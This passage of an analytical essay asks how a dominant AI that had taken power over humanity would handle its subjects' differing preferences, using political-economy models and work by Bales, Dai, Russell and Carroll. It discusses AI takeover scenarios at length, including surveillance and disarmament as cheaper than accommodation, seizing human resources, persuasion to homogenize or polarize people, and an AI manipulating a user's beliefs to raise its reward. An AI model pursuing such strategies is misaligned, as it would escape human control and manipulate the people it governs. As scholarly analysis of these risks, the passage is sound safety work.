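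Critics question the aim more than the results. Volpe argues that a system that treats consensus as the goal may undermine the free exchange of reasons that makes discussion worthwhile. Palomo Hernández points out that someone has to choose what the system optimizes, and that this choice favors one idea of what discussion is for. A more practical worry is that a statement can win broad support by being vague. Nearly everyone in a divided district could endorse "courts should treat people fairly", but the government would still have to decide whether the judges apply religious law.

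*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a version that might avoid this problem. The system could draft a statement of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y" and leave Y to a vote or negotiation. A government could use such a statement to decide which policies everyone can share and which to tailor. *Habermolt* (2026) summarizes a different approach by Fish and colleagues, who select a set of statements that represents the range of opinions proportionally, so a minority keeps its own statement and does not have to fit into a common one.

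All of these systems are limited by how much time people have. A model can read thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to write, read the drafts and come back to criticize them. *Habermolt* proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate on their behalf. This saves time, but the AI again has to predict what the person would think, and a representative that treats its person as a typical member of a group will agree to things that person would reject.

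*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also notes that some groups are less willing than others to accept AI mediation. If the people who refuse are the ones current policy suits worst, the system will overestimate how much people agree.

Participants in the Habermas Machine study lived in the same country, could all discuss the questions in English, and did not have to live under the statements they endorsed. Someone may approve of a fair-minded statement about taxes and still vote against paying more. Participants also had little reason to misstate their views, because the statements did not affect their money or their laws. If a government used the same system to set preference-based transfers, the system would base its statements on what people wrote, including any exaggerated losses.

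## Whether a dominant AI could ignore its subjects' differences

Even if a ruler could use a system like the Habermas Machine to learn exactly what everybody wanted, the ruler would still need a reason to act on it. Human rulers usually have one, because their subjects pay the taxes, staff the army and sometimes revolt. Bales gives two similar reasons why an AI might seek power over people. Their labor could help it reach its goals, and if they acted freely they might shut it down or build a competitor. An AI might also care how its subjects fare, but Bales mostly sets this aside by assuming that its goals include no respect for human flourishing.

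Discontent could therefore hurt a dominant AI by reducing the labor or revenue it gets from its subjects, by leading to resistance, or by lowering its subjects' welfare, if the AI wants that welfare to be high. Bales does not ask whether a varied population would be more costly for an AI to govern than a uniform one. The answers have to be inferred from models of human rulers.

### An AI that still needs human workers

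Suppose an AI controls every army but still needs people to mine copper and repair power lines. Bales allows for this, since an AI could be strong in the abilities needed to seize power and weak in others. Its subjects could then hurt it by refusing to work, as Sheikh Mujibur Rahman's followers threatened to do in 1971. The AI would bear only some of its subjects' heterogeneity cost this way, because most people who dislike the language of the courts will still go to work.

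How much the AI would have to pay depends on who the workers are. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, a ruler can choose the cheapest supporters, who live close to the government. But an employer needs particular skills, and the people who have them may be anywhere on the line. Take a single world government with ga = 200 and amounts in units of k, so that people lose 50 on average and 100 at the ends. If the AI needs one person in a hundred, keeping these workers content costs:

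| Whom the AI needs | How it compensates them | Cost per head of the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% closest to its policy | Same tax cut for everybody | 1 |
| 1% spread evenly along the line | Same tax cut for everybody | 100 |
| 1% spread evenly along the line | Same wage supplement for each worker | 1 |
| 1% spread evenly along the line | Supplement equal to each worker's own loss | 0.5 |

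An AI that could raise wages only for the workers it needed would not have to pay the other 99 percent anything. The bill would also shrink as the AI needed fewer workers. If automation meant it needed only one person in ten thousand, the last figure would fall to 0.005.

All of this assumes that the AI pays its workers rather than forcing them to work. Bales thinks trade could well be the better option. War is expensive even for the winner, and people attacked by an AI would probably retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. They might also ally with competing AIs, but a dominant AI by definition has no rival strong enough to make such an alliance decisive.

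Bales also cites research by Martin and colleagues, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely because each partner is easier to replace. He suggests that trade might therefore keep the peace best in a world with just one advanced AI. This seems right only as long as people are hard to replace. Once machines can do a miner's job, the AI can replace the miner even if there is no other country or AI to trade with.

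Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of abilities at which an AI could control people but would still gain from their labor or be threatened by their anger. He is unsure that this zone exists, because any AI able to control humanity might already be too capable to need people. But if AI abilities grow gradually, a dominant AI may depend on human workers for a time, and their differences would then make them harder to govern.

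### The comparison with oil states

*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the use of AI, compares governments in an automated economy to states that depend on oil revenue. Its argument draws on Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe a "gradual disempowerment" of citizens. Governments now respond to people because the economy depends on them. If the economy comes to depend on AI instead, and most revenue comes from taxing AI capital, governments no longer need their citizens' support. *Position* gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as existing examples, and claims that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty", largely because the state has no incentive to look after them.

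That claim is wrong for at least two of the three countries. Average incomes in Saudi Arabia and Oman are well above the world average, and both governments spend oil money on schools and hospitals for their citizens. Poverty is widespread in Venezuela, but the country already lived on oil in the 1970s, when it was one of the richest in Latin America. Oil revenue seems to remove one reason for a ruler to treat people well without determining how the ruler treats them. A weaker version of the comparison is more plausible, and it is closer to Olsson and Hansson's point about rulers who live off land and minerals.

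Living standards are also a poor measure of heterogeneity cost. A citizen may live near a free hospital and still own a deed he can't read. Paying every citizen the same amount may prevent unrest, but it is not a preference-based transfer, because people whom the law suits perfectly receive just as much. Oil states could therefore give their citizens generous sums while ignoring their differences almost completely.

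An AI may be able to ignore its subjects' differences even more than the comparison suggests. A king with an oil field still needs soldiers, police and officials, who have relatives among his subjects. An AI with an automated economy might not need any of these workers.

Writers disagree about how likely anything like this is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. His subject is the concentration of wealth and power, which could happen even if everyone agreed about every law.

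### An automated economy with secure defenses

Suppose machines do all the work and nobody can damage the AI, so its required support, δ, is close to zero. Under one world government, a rent-maximizing ruler gives up gaδ/2 per person to keep enough people content. With ga = 200 and δ = 0.001, that is 0.1, while subjects lose 50 on average. If preferences were twice as far apart, doubling a, the ruler would lose another 0.1 per person and subjects another 50 on average. At δ = 0, the ruler would lose nothing, however varied the population was.

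No human ruler can completely ignore their subjects' differences, because somebody has to carry out the orders. An argument about companies suggests how an AI might. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Many industries would be more efficient with larger companies, but companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If every pair of workers had to spend a dollar reconciling their aims, 100 workers would spend 4,950 dollars and 200 workers would spend 19,900. Doubling the staff roughly quadruples the cost, much as doubling the length of the line quadruples the subjects' total loss.

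Dai attributes many of these costs to differences in values. Employees hide information that would hurt them, so managers have to check on them. Copies of one AI that shared an aim could ask each other for the truth and believe the answer. If only output matters, Dai sees no reason why one AI should not control everything.

This claim is directly about heterogeneity, but among an organization's workers rather than the people it governs. Dai shows why the difference matters in a reply to a reader, using the example of a monopolist who cannot tell what each customer would pay. Suppose one customer values a product at 10, another values it at 4, and each unit costs 1 to make. The seller earns 9 by charging 10 and selling one unit, but only 6 by charging 4 and selling two, so it charges 10 and the second customer goes without. A separate, lower price for the second customer would benefit both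 the seller and that customer, but then the first customer would also claim to value the product at 4. One AI in charge of every company and ministry would not have this problem with its own copies, but its subjects would still have the same reason to misstate how much a law burdens them.

The loyalty of the copies still matters for δ. One reader of Dai's post quotes a similar passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom observes that an AI would have no "disgruntled employees" for competitors to poach or bribe. Dai and Bostrom were writing about companies and AI projects. But if an AI's soldiers, police and tax collectors were also parts of the AI, it could enforce a law that every human opposed. A human leader whom such an AI obeyed could also enforce his orders without human support.

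Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to Dai, doubted that conflicting aims explain most of the trouble in large organizations. He said that in the large companies where he had worked, the problem was that the plan was too big and complex to understand easily, and that copies of an AI might also need a lot of effort to keep each other informed. Dai answered that a company with loyal staff could let its divisions run like separate firms and step in only when coordination would help. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, partly because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals had once expected, based on theory alone, that central planning would outperform markets.

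Both accepted that the argument is limited, because copies of a single AI may share an aim, but a collection of services, each built for its own task, probably would not. If a dominant AI were a group of such services, it would have some of the difficulties a human government has with its own staff. Shah's main worry was political, and he thought the argument should make people more concerned about stable authoritarian regimes, where the people no longer have effective control over the government.

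Bales points out that an AI that needed nothing from people would have little incentive to hold power over them, so it might not bother to govern them. John Wentworth, in *Three Notions of "Power"*, attributes much of the intrusiveness of human governments to their leaders' craving for dominance. He suspects that a government that wanted only resources would enforce property rights and contracts, collect moderate taxes and otherwise leave people alone. An AI that governed this way would ignore people's differences by making few laws for them to disagree about, so their heterogeneity cost might be low.

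One commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines a single AI that keeps a monopoly on violence. If it fully protected weaker agents from one another, they would mostly withdraw into their own affairs. If it let them attack or exploit each other in ways that did not threaten it, some would win and form smaller hierarchies beneath it. People would then bear a heterogeneity cost under local rulers whose rise the AI had not prevented. Another objection in the discussion is that a dominant AI could handle everything itself and would have no use for a market. These are brief online remarks, and nobody in the discussion works out which arrangement such an AI would prefer.

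An AI with no need for people could also take the land and energy they depend on. Bales considers this most likely if the AI's goals are so ambitious that it can always use more resources. The result could be far worse for people than any law that fits their preferences badly, but it would not be a heterogeneity cost, because people who agreed about everything would suffer just as much.

### An AI that small groups can damage

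A dominant AI cannot lose control to a rival, but a few people might still be able to wreck a power station or a chip factory. Friedman's objection, that a ruler has to satisfy anyone desperate enough to attack, would then apply.

The AI could satisfy everybody, or it could try to make discontented people harmless. Suppose that each of them independently has a small chance of doing serious damage in a given year:

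| Discontented people | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in a million | more than 99.99% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1% |

Satisfying nine tenths of the ten million would still leave the AI in danger. It would have to satisfy 99.9 percent of them to bring the risk down to 1 percent. Disarming and watching people could achieve the same without changing any laws, if it made each attack a thousand times less likely to succeed. Friedman is right that a few enemies can be enough to endanger a ruler, but for an AI that can easily watch everyone, this may be a reason to do that instead of trying to satisfy people.

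Surveillance might make people angrier. But in this example, even if it made ten times as many people discontented, the risk would rise only from 1 percent to about 10 percent, still much lower than without surveillance. The harder problem is an attack that the AI fails to imagine, because watching people does little good if the AI doesn't know what to look for.

Bales thinks removing the threat might require little more than keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. But an AI with unbounded goals might regard even minor interference as a threat and become much more repressive.

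The value of such control depends on the alternative. With ga = 200, if the AI otherwise had to give everyone the same tax cut, making people harmless would reduce its costs from 20 per head to as little as 1. If it could compensate each person separately, keeping everyone content would cost about 14 per head, so control would save only about 13. An AI that was good at compensating people would therefore have less reason to police them.

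The cost of watching people probably depends more on their number than on their diversity, because an AI that cannot tell who is discontented has to watch everyone. Suppose surveillance costs 10 dollars a person. Watching eight billion people then costs 80 billion dollars, whether a tenth or half of them dislike the AI's policy. Compensating only the discontented, at 100 dollars each, would cost 80 billion dollars if they were a tenth of the population and 400 billion if they were half. Diversity would still add something to the cost of surveillance, because most languages take more tokens to process than English and a population with more grievances would produce more suspects to investigate. But if people spoke the same languages and differed only in the laws they wanted, most of the cost would stay the same.

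A larger population would then take the AI more resources to govern even if everyone in it agreed. The subjects would bear the whole loss from the badly fitting policy and would also have to live under surveillance.

Some people might be too dangerous for the AI to disarm. Bales describes a situation in which humans have very destructive weapons that would survive a first strike. The AI might then leave them enough resources for a minimally flourishing civilization, because taking everything would not be worth the retaliation. The AI would have to satisfy the people who could use the weapons, so this would help a badly served minority only if it had some of them or if the people who did cared about its laws.

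### An AI that cares about its subjects

Bales mentions several ways an AI might come to respect human interests. Its developers might control its goals well enough to ensure some minimal respect, training might leave it with rules against harming people, or it might come to care for people by reflecting on reasons. If it cared about their welfare, their heterogeneity cost would also be a cost to the AI. The AI's security would not reduce this cost, which would arise even if nobody complained.

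The line model can show what this would change. Suppose the AI counts some fraction w of its subjects' losses as its own and also counts the cost k of each provincial government. With N provinces, it bears w × ga/(4N) + kN per head. With ga = 200 and amounts in units of k, it would choose:

| Weight on subjects' losses (w) | Number of provinces | Subjects' average loss | Total that the AI counts |
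|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

An AI that gave its subjects' losses a weight of w would divide the world as would a ruler who needs the support of a share δ = w/2 of the population. If it gave those losses full weight (w = 1), it would choose the efficient number of provinces. If w were below 0.04, it would still impose a single policy on everyone, so a slight concern for human welfare might not change how it governed.

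An AI that cared about everyone's welfare would help different people than a ruler who needs support or fears sabotage. A ruler who needs the support of half the population looks after the half that is easiest to satisfy, and one who fears sabotage looks after the people who can commit it. The AI would also count losses among scattered minorities that could never organize a strike or a revolt. If the whole population doubled, including these minorities, the AI's total loss would double too, but the average loss per person would stay the same.

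This result depends on how the AI defines welfare. If it judged people's lives only by their health and income, it would miss most of what Datta's villager lost. He would be well fed and have a good doctor, so the AI could count him as fully satisfied even though he couldn't read the deed he was signing.

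## Whether a dominant AI could remove or accommodate those differences

If the AI has a reason to mind that Datta's villager can't read his deed, either because it cares about him or because it needs him to keep working, it could tailor its policy by writing the deed in Bengali, or homogenize by teaching him Urdu and persuading him that Urdu was the right choice. An AI that can draft a law code overnight and talk to every citizen at once might be able to do either with far fewer resources than Pakistan needed, but some of the obstacles have little to do with a lack of resources.

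### Many policies under one ruler

The line model can also describe tailoring if N is the number of separate policy regimes under one ruler. At the best N, the average loss from distance plus each person's share of the regimes' fixed costs equals √(gak). With ga = 200 and k = 1, the total is 14, the same as with the efficient number of states, compared with 51 under one policy. Alesina and Spolaore do not calculate this for an AI. The figures here and below are simple arithmetic on a model of human states, and they apply to an AI only if the model does.

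The cost per head stays the same if the population grows because the line gets longer:

| Length of the line | Best number of regimes | Cost per head with that number | Cost per head under one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14.1 | 51 |
| 2 | 14 | 14.1 | 100.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.1 | 200.3 |

If the AI uses the best number of regimes, doubling the length of the line doubles the subjects' total loss instead of quadrupling it. If the population grows through births and the line stays the same length, the cost per head falls, because more people share each regime's fixed cost. Doubling the population this way raises the best number of regimes from 7 to 10 and lowers the cost per head from 14 to 10.

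Cheaper administration also helps, but less than proportionally. If k falls a hundredfold, to 0.01, the best number of regimes rises to 71 and the cost per head falls only tenfold, to about 1.4.

An AI could attach these regimes to people instead of territories, as the Ottomans did with their religious courts, and so serve minorities who live scattered among the majority. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, suggesting that a machine could in principle learn billions of separate models, each predicting which life a particular person would prefer.

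That would work well for choosing someone's doctor or school, but people who live under different laws still need rules for disputes with each other. Seven regimes make 21 pairs that could need such rules, and 71 regimes make 2,485. Suppose k is 0.01 and working out the rules for each pair costs 0.001 per head. The best number of regimes then falls from 71 to 34, and the cost per head rises from 1.4 to 2.4.

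### Decisions that everyone has to share

Some decisions can't differ between regimes. A regime that allows heavy coal burning also warms the places that ban it. Spolaore counts the ability to deal with effects that cross regional borders among the advantages of large jurisdictions. A world ruler could use this advantage fully only by imposing one climate policy on people who want different ones. It would also have to overrule one group if one wanted to mine a hill that another considered sacred.

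The table shows the cost per head if some share of people's disagreement concerns decisions like these. It leaves out the small fixed cost of making the shared decisions.

| Share of disagreement about indivisible decisions | Cost per head, k = 1 | Cost per head, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 18.4 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 35 | 26 |

At 10 percent, shared decisions account for 5 of the 6.3 that remain after administrative costs fall. Cheaper administration cannot reduce that part. Better prediction could help the AI find the compromise with the smallest total loss and work out whom to compensate, but people would still disagree.

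A dominant AI might face fewer indivisible decisions than a human state, because it would have no rival states to fight or make treaties with. But its rule would add another indivisible decision, which is whether an AI should govern people at all. People who think it shouldn't would not be satisfied with a regime of their own if the AI still ran it.

### Objections to other people's laws

Tailoring works less well when people also care about policies that apply only to others. Khan would have lost little if clerks in East Bengal had worked in Bengali, but he objected to what this would mean for Pakistan. Someone may likewise find it intolerable that daughters in the next village inherit half as much as sons, although no court will apply that rule to her own family.

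Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists related difficulties among the unsolved problems of designing machines that serve many people. Some preferences are relative, so what satisfies one person depends on what others have. If two groups each want higher status than the other, no set of policies can satisfy both.

Tailoring policies to different groups increases the loss people feel from how strangers are governed. On the line, a single policy in the middle is on average a quarter of the line's length from what a person prefers. With many regimes, the policy governing a randomly chosen stranger is on average about a third of the line's length away. If people mind a stranger's policy one fifth as much as their own, the cost per head is 61 under one policy and 27 with seven regimes. With 71 regimes and k = 0.01, it is still about 15, and more than 13 of that comes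 from how the AI treats other people.

Tailoring is still by far the better option in this example, but lower administrative costs wouldn't reduce most of the remaining loss, and neither would knowing exactly who is offended. The AI could keep people ignorant of how others live, though that would be hard if they trade, travel or marry across regimes.

### Exaggerated grievances

Getting people to say honestly what they want is fairly easy under a single policy. Computer scientists study this as the problem of where to build a public facility, such as a hospital, when everybody wants it nearby and might lie about where they live. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) describes the standard solution for one facility on a line, which is to build it at the median of the reported positions. This minimizes the total distance to the facility, and nobody gains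 by lying.

Suppose five people want a policy set at 0, 20, 50, 70 and 100. A ruler who uses the median would set it at 50. If the person at 70 claims to be at 100, the policy stays at 50, and if they claim a position below 50, it moves further from what they want. If the ruler used the average instead, claiming 100 would move the policy from 48 to 54.

A ruler who offers two policies gives people a new reason to lie. Suppose three people prefer a policy at 0, two prefer 30 and one prefers 100. Each uses the closer policy and loses the distance between it and the one they prefer. The total loss is smallest with policies at 0 and 100, when the two people at 30 lose 30 each and nobody else loses anything. If one of those two claims to prefer 41 and the ruler believes it, the ruler will move the second policy from 100 to 41. The liar's loss falls from 30 to 11, but the person at 100 now loses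 59, and the total loss rises from 60 to 81.

*On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2012) shows how hard it is to prevent misreporting without using money or chance. It proves that with two facilities and at least five people, any rule that gives nobody a reason to lie can do arbitrarily badly unless it lets one particular person dictate or puts the facilities at the two most extreme positions reported. Choosing the extremes can also be very wasteful. If one person is at 0, 98 are at 1 and one is at 100, the best two positions leave a total loss of 1, while the extremes leave 98. With three or more facilities, no rule that avoids money and chance, gives nobody a reason to lie and treats everyone alike can guarantee any limit on the loss.

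*Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) finds that the loss can still grow in proportion to the number of people even if the ruler tolerates lies that bring the liar a limited gain.

These are worst cases, and rules that use chance can do better. Fotakis and Tzamos cite a random rule for two facilities that keeps the expected loss within four times the lowest possible. If the ruler can also forbid people to use some of the facilities, there are rules for any number of facilities that give people no reason to lie, but the guaranteed limit on the loss rises with the number, reaching 28 times the lowest possible for seven. In a large population, one liar would rarely change the outcome, and the greater danger to an AI would be a leader who tells a million followers what to report.

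A ruler can discourage individuals from lying by charging each person for the net loss that their report causes others. In the example with six people, the claim of 41 would cause the person at 100 a loss of 59 and spare the other person at 30 a loss of 19, so the liar would have to pay 40 for a gain of 19. But if both people at 30 claim to be at 50, neither has to pay anything, because the other's reported gain equals the loss to the person at 100. Each liar then gains 10. An AI that used such charges would still have to guard against groups that coordinate their reports.

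Better prediction would ease the problem, since an AI that knew what people wanted would not need to ask. *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design* (2022) proposes rules that use predictions of people's private information when they are accurate and limit the damage when they are not. *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) allows a small share of the predictions to be completely wrong. When a single policy covers ten separate issues, asking people guarantees a loss of at most 3.2 times the lowest possible, while using predictions that are right for 95 percent of people guarantees at most 1.22 times.

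The gain is much smaller for two policies. Suppose 50 people are at 0 and 50 are at 1, but the AI wrongly places one of them very far away. Minimizing the predicted loss then puts one policy there, leaving the other 99 people to share the second. Barak and colleagues combine predictions with people's own reports, which lowers the guaranteed limit on the loss from 4 times the lowest possible loss to 3.6 times, plus an amount that grows with the share of wrong predictions. A simpler rule works well when each policy must serve some minimum share of the population, but then the smallest minorities, who often have the most to gain from tailoring, may not get a policy of their own.

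People could also act to mislead the AI's predictions. Russell wants machines to learn preferences mainly from behavior, and he notes that people behave differently when a machine is learning from them. For example, if districts that rioted got better terms, more districts might riot.

Governments bargain in much the same way. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* describes how states that would lose little from an agreement may claim to be vulnerable to avoid paying or to collect compensation. In the model of *Uniform or Different Policies*, regions show their reluctance by delaying. Separate policies and side payments suit local conditions better, but they give the regions more to bargain over, so agreement takes longer. Insisting on one policy for all can then be more efficient. An AI that could impose terms without waiting for consent would avoid the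 delay, but it would also lose the information the delay provides about who really objects.

### Promises from a ruler nobody can remove

None of these rules works unless people believe the ruler will follow it. A group that admits it would accept a small payment takes a risk, because the AI could use the admission to pay the group less in future.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies why leaders are tempted to withhold what they owe to past supporters. In his model, absolute leaders who answer to no third party can credibly recruit only limited support, and they do better by organizing their supporters into a court that could bring them down. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, similarly argues that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite enough power to become challengers.

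England is the usual example of a government that gained by accepting limits. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, lenders came to trust the government to repay its debts, so it could borrow far more at lower rates and fight France more effectively.

A dominant AI cannot copy this arrangement and remain dominant, because a court that could remove it would be a rival. It might still have reason to keep its promises if it had to deal with the same groups for centuries and wanted their cooperation. An AI whose goals included keeping its word would not be tempted to break it, but its subjects would have to know it had those goals, and most of them could not check. They would need to be able to predict the AI, so improving its ability to predict them would not help.

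An AI would have to offer larger concessions to people who doubt that it will honor them. Suppose autonomy is worth 1 unit a year to a region whose people discount the future at 5 percent. If they expect it to last forever, it is worth 20 units to them today. If they think there is a 15 percent chance each year that the AI will withdraw it, it is worth only about 5, so the AI would have to offer roughly four times as much to have the same effect. This matters only to an AI that needs something from people. An AI that only wanted them to be well off could give them autonomy whether or not they trusted it to last.

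### What cheap persuasion would change

If accommodating people is this complicated, the AI might prefer to change what they want. In short experiments, language models already persuade people more effectively than skilled human debaters, although most of the effect fades within months. Even an AI that could persuade people much better might not want to change their preferences.

In the model of Alesina and Reich, easier persuasion changes only the cost of homogenizing a population. A secure dictator would still not homogenize his subjects if it cost a thousand times less, while a ruler who bears some of his subjects' loss would homogenize them more as the cost fell.

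How much the AI would gain depends on how well it already tailors. The table shows what it would save by halving everyone's distance from the policies on offer, if it counted its subjects' losses in full:

| How the AI governs | Cost per head before | Cost per head after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 51 | 26 | 25 |
| Best number of regimes, k = 1 | 14.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Best number of regimes, k = 0.01 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

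An AI that can easily tailor policies to different groups therefore has much less reason to homogenize them. It would gain little by persuading people to want the same inheritance law. But tailoring cannot settle every disagreement, and the AI might gain a lot by persuading people to agree on a climate policy or to tolerate their neighbors' courts. Alesina and Reich note that a mix of skills and backgrounds can make an economy more productive, so an AI that still relied on human work would have reason to keep some differences.

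Cheap persuasion can also give a ruler a reason to keep people divided. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policy but may want a different policy next year. As a made-up example, suppose 70 percent of people support policy A, the elite wants A today, there is an even chance it will want B next year, and moving opinion by x points costs x²/100. If the elite waits, it has an even chance of having to move opinion by 20 points at a cost of 4, so its expected cost is 2. If it moves opinion 10 points toward an even split now, it pays 1 and has an even chance of paying 1 more next year, so its expected cost is 1.5.

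In the model with a single elite, the elite turns some people against a policy it currently supports. Cheaper persuasion brings society to an even split sooner, and at that point half the people oppose whatever the elite does. When two rival elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to push opinion far enough to one side that the other cannot easily reverse it. A dominant AI has no rival, so the single-elite model fits it better, but only if the AI needs a majority. An AI that could govern without one would have no reason to divide the public evenly.

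Persuasion might provoke a backlash too, even if it took an AI little effort. German-American parents resisted the language bans because they could see what the state was doing and could teach their children at home. People are less likely to resist a friendly conversation if they don't recognize it as part of a campaign. But an AI that ran every school and office might find it difficult to hide the campaign forever. If people found out, they might stop believing anything it told them, including what the law was.

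Alesina and Reich also warn that people who have more in common can organize a revolt more easily. This would matter mainly to an AI that depended on human workers. A strike might stop all of its mines if the miners shared a language, but only a tenth of them if the miners spoke ten languages and could not talk to each other. A human ruler who wants everyone to understand the law has usually had to teach them a common language, which they can also use to organize against him. An AI might avoid this problem by translating the law into each miner's language, since miners from different groups would still have to speak to each other through the AI.

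### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Alesina and Reich's rulers homogenize people to protect themselves or to govern more cheaply. An AI that was trying to please people might homogenize them for a different reason, which Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, illustrates with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their designers reward them when users click. Russell argues that the algorithms can get more reward by making users' clicks more predictable than by just learning what users like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

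This explains why an algorithm could have an incentive to change people, but not how much it has changed them. In the book, Russell blames such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, a much larger claim than the incentive can support. In the later chapter on the problem of control, he writes only that they may be contributing to polarization and extremism.

An AI that measured its success by how satisfied its subjects were could have the same incentive. It could reduce the villager's loss to zero by printing his deed in Bengali or by making him happy with Urdu, and both would count equally by its measure. A ruler who cared only about revenue would have no such incentive as long as the villager paid his taxes, so an AI that cared about its subjects might do more to change them.

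Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize this problem by letting a person's standard of success change as the person does. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first and scores the AI −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores it +100 each time. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will always convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, even though he originally wanted it never to show him such things.

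Judging the AI by Bob's original wishes avoids this only if he starts out skeptical. If he is already a believer, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and may prevent him from changing his mind. An AI that governed by this standard would hold people to whatever they wanted on the day it took over.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people would not want or is so cautious that in many situations the AI should do nothing. An AI that runs schools can hardly do nothing, because it has to choose a language to teach in, and young children have no settled opinion about official languages for it to respect.

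*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book, reports that he asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to prefer B. Sometimes it does, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes. But few people wish to stop caring about their own language, so a rule against changing people's preferences without their consent would still protect the villager.

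Russell wants machines to pursue what people prefer while remaining uncertain about what that is. He cites research suggesting that such a machine would generally avoid changing things whose value to people it did not know. If that caution extended to people's preferences, it would be an argument against homogenization. But he also lists removing the incentive to change people among the unsolved problems.

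### Differences among the AI's own agents

An AI that governed each group differently would probably need many agents, and these might want different things. Suppose it assigned one agent to each group and rewarded that agent for satisfying the group's members. The agent for a group of miners and the agent for the people downstream would then disagree about how clean the river should be. Each agent would also have a reason to exaggerate its group's losses, so the problem of getting honest reports would reappear inside the government.

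In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai expects copies of one AI to be able to specialize and still share the aims of the whole. If he is right, a copy could learn everything about the miners without taking their side.

Dai contrasts this with a workforce of emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. An organization that gave each task to the emulation best at it would end up with many different sets of values. If it used copies of one person, they would agree with each other but do many of the tasks less well.

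Dai thinks competition would favor a single AI over separate AI services, each built for one task, because the services would waste effort on conflicts of interest. This competitive pressure would be weaker once an AI was dominant, since no rival could displace it for being inefficient. If a group of services had taken power together, their disagreements could therefore last.

Agents with different aims might also benefit the people they govern. If the miners' agent could block a decision by the others, the AI's promises to the miners would be easier to believe, much as in Myerson's court. But the agents would then have to bargain over every shared decision, and the AI would bear a cost of disagreement even if its human subjects could do nothing to it.
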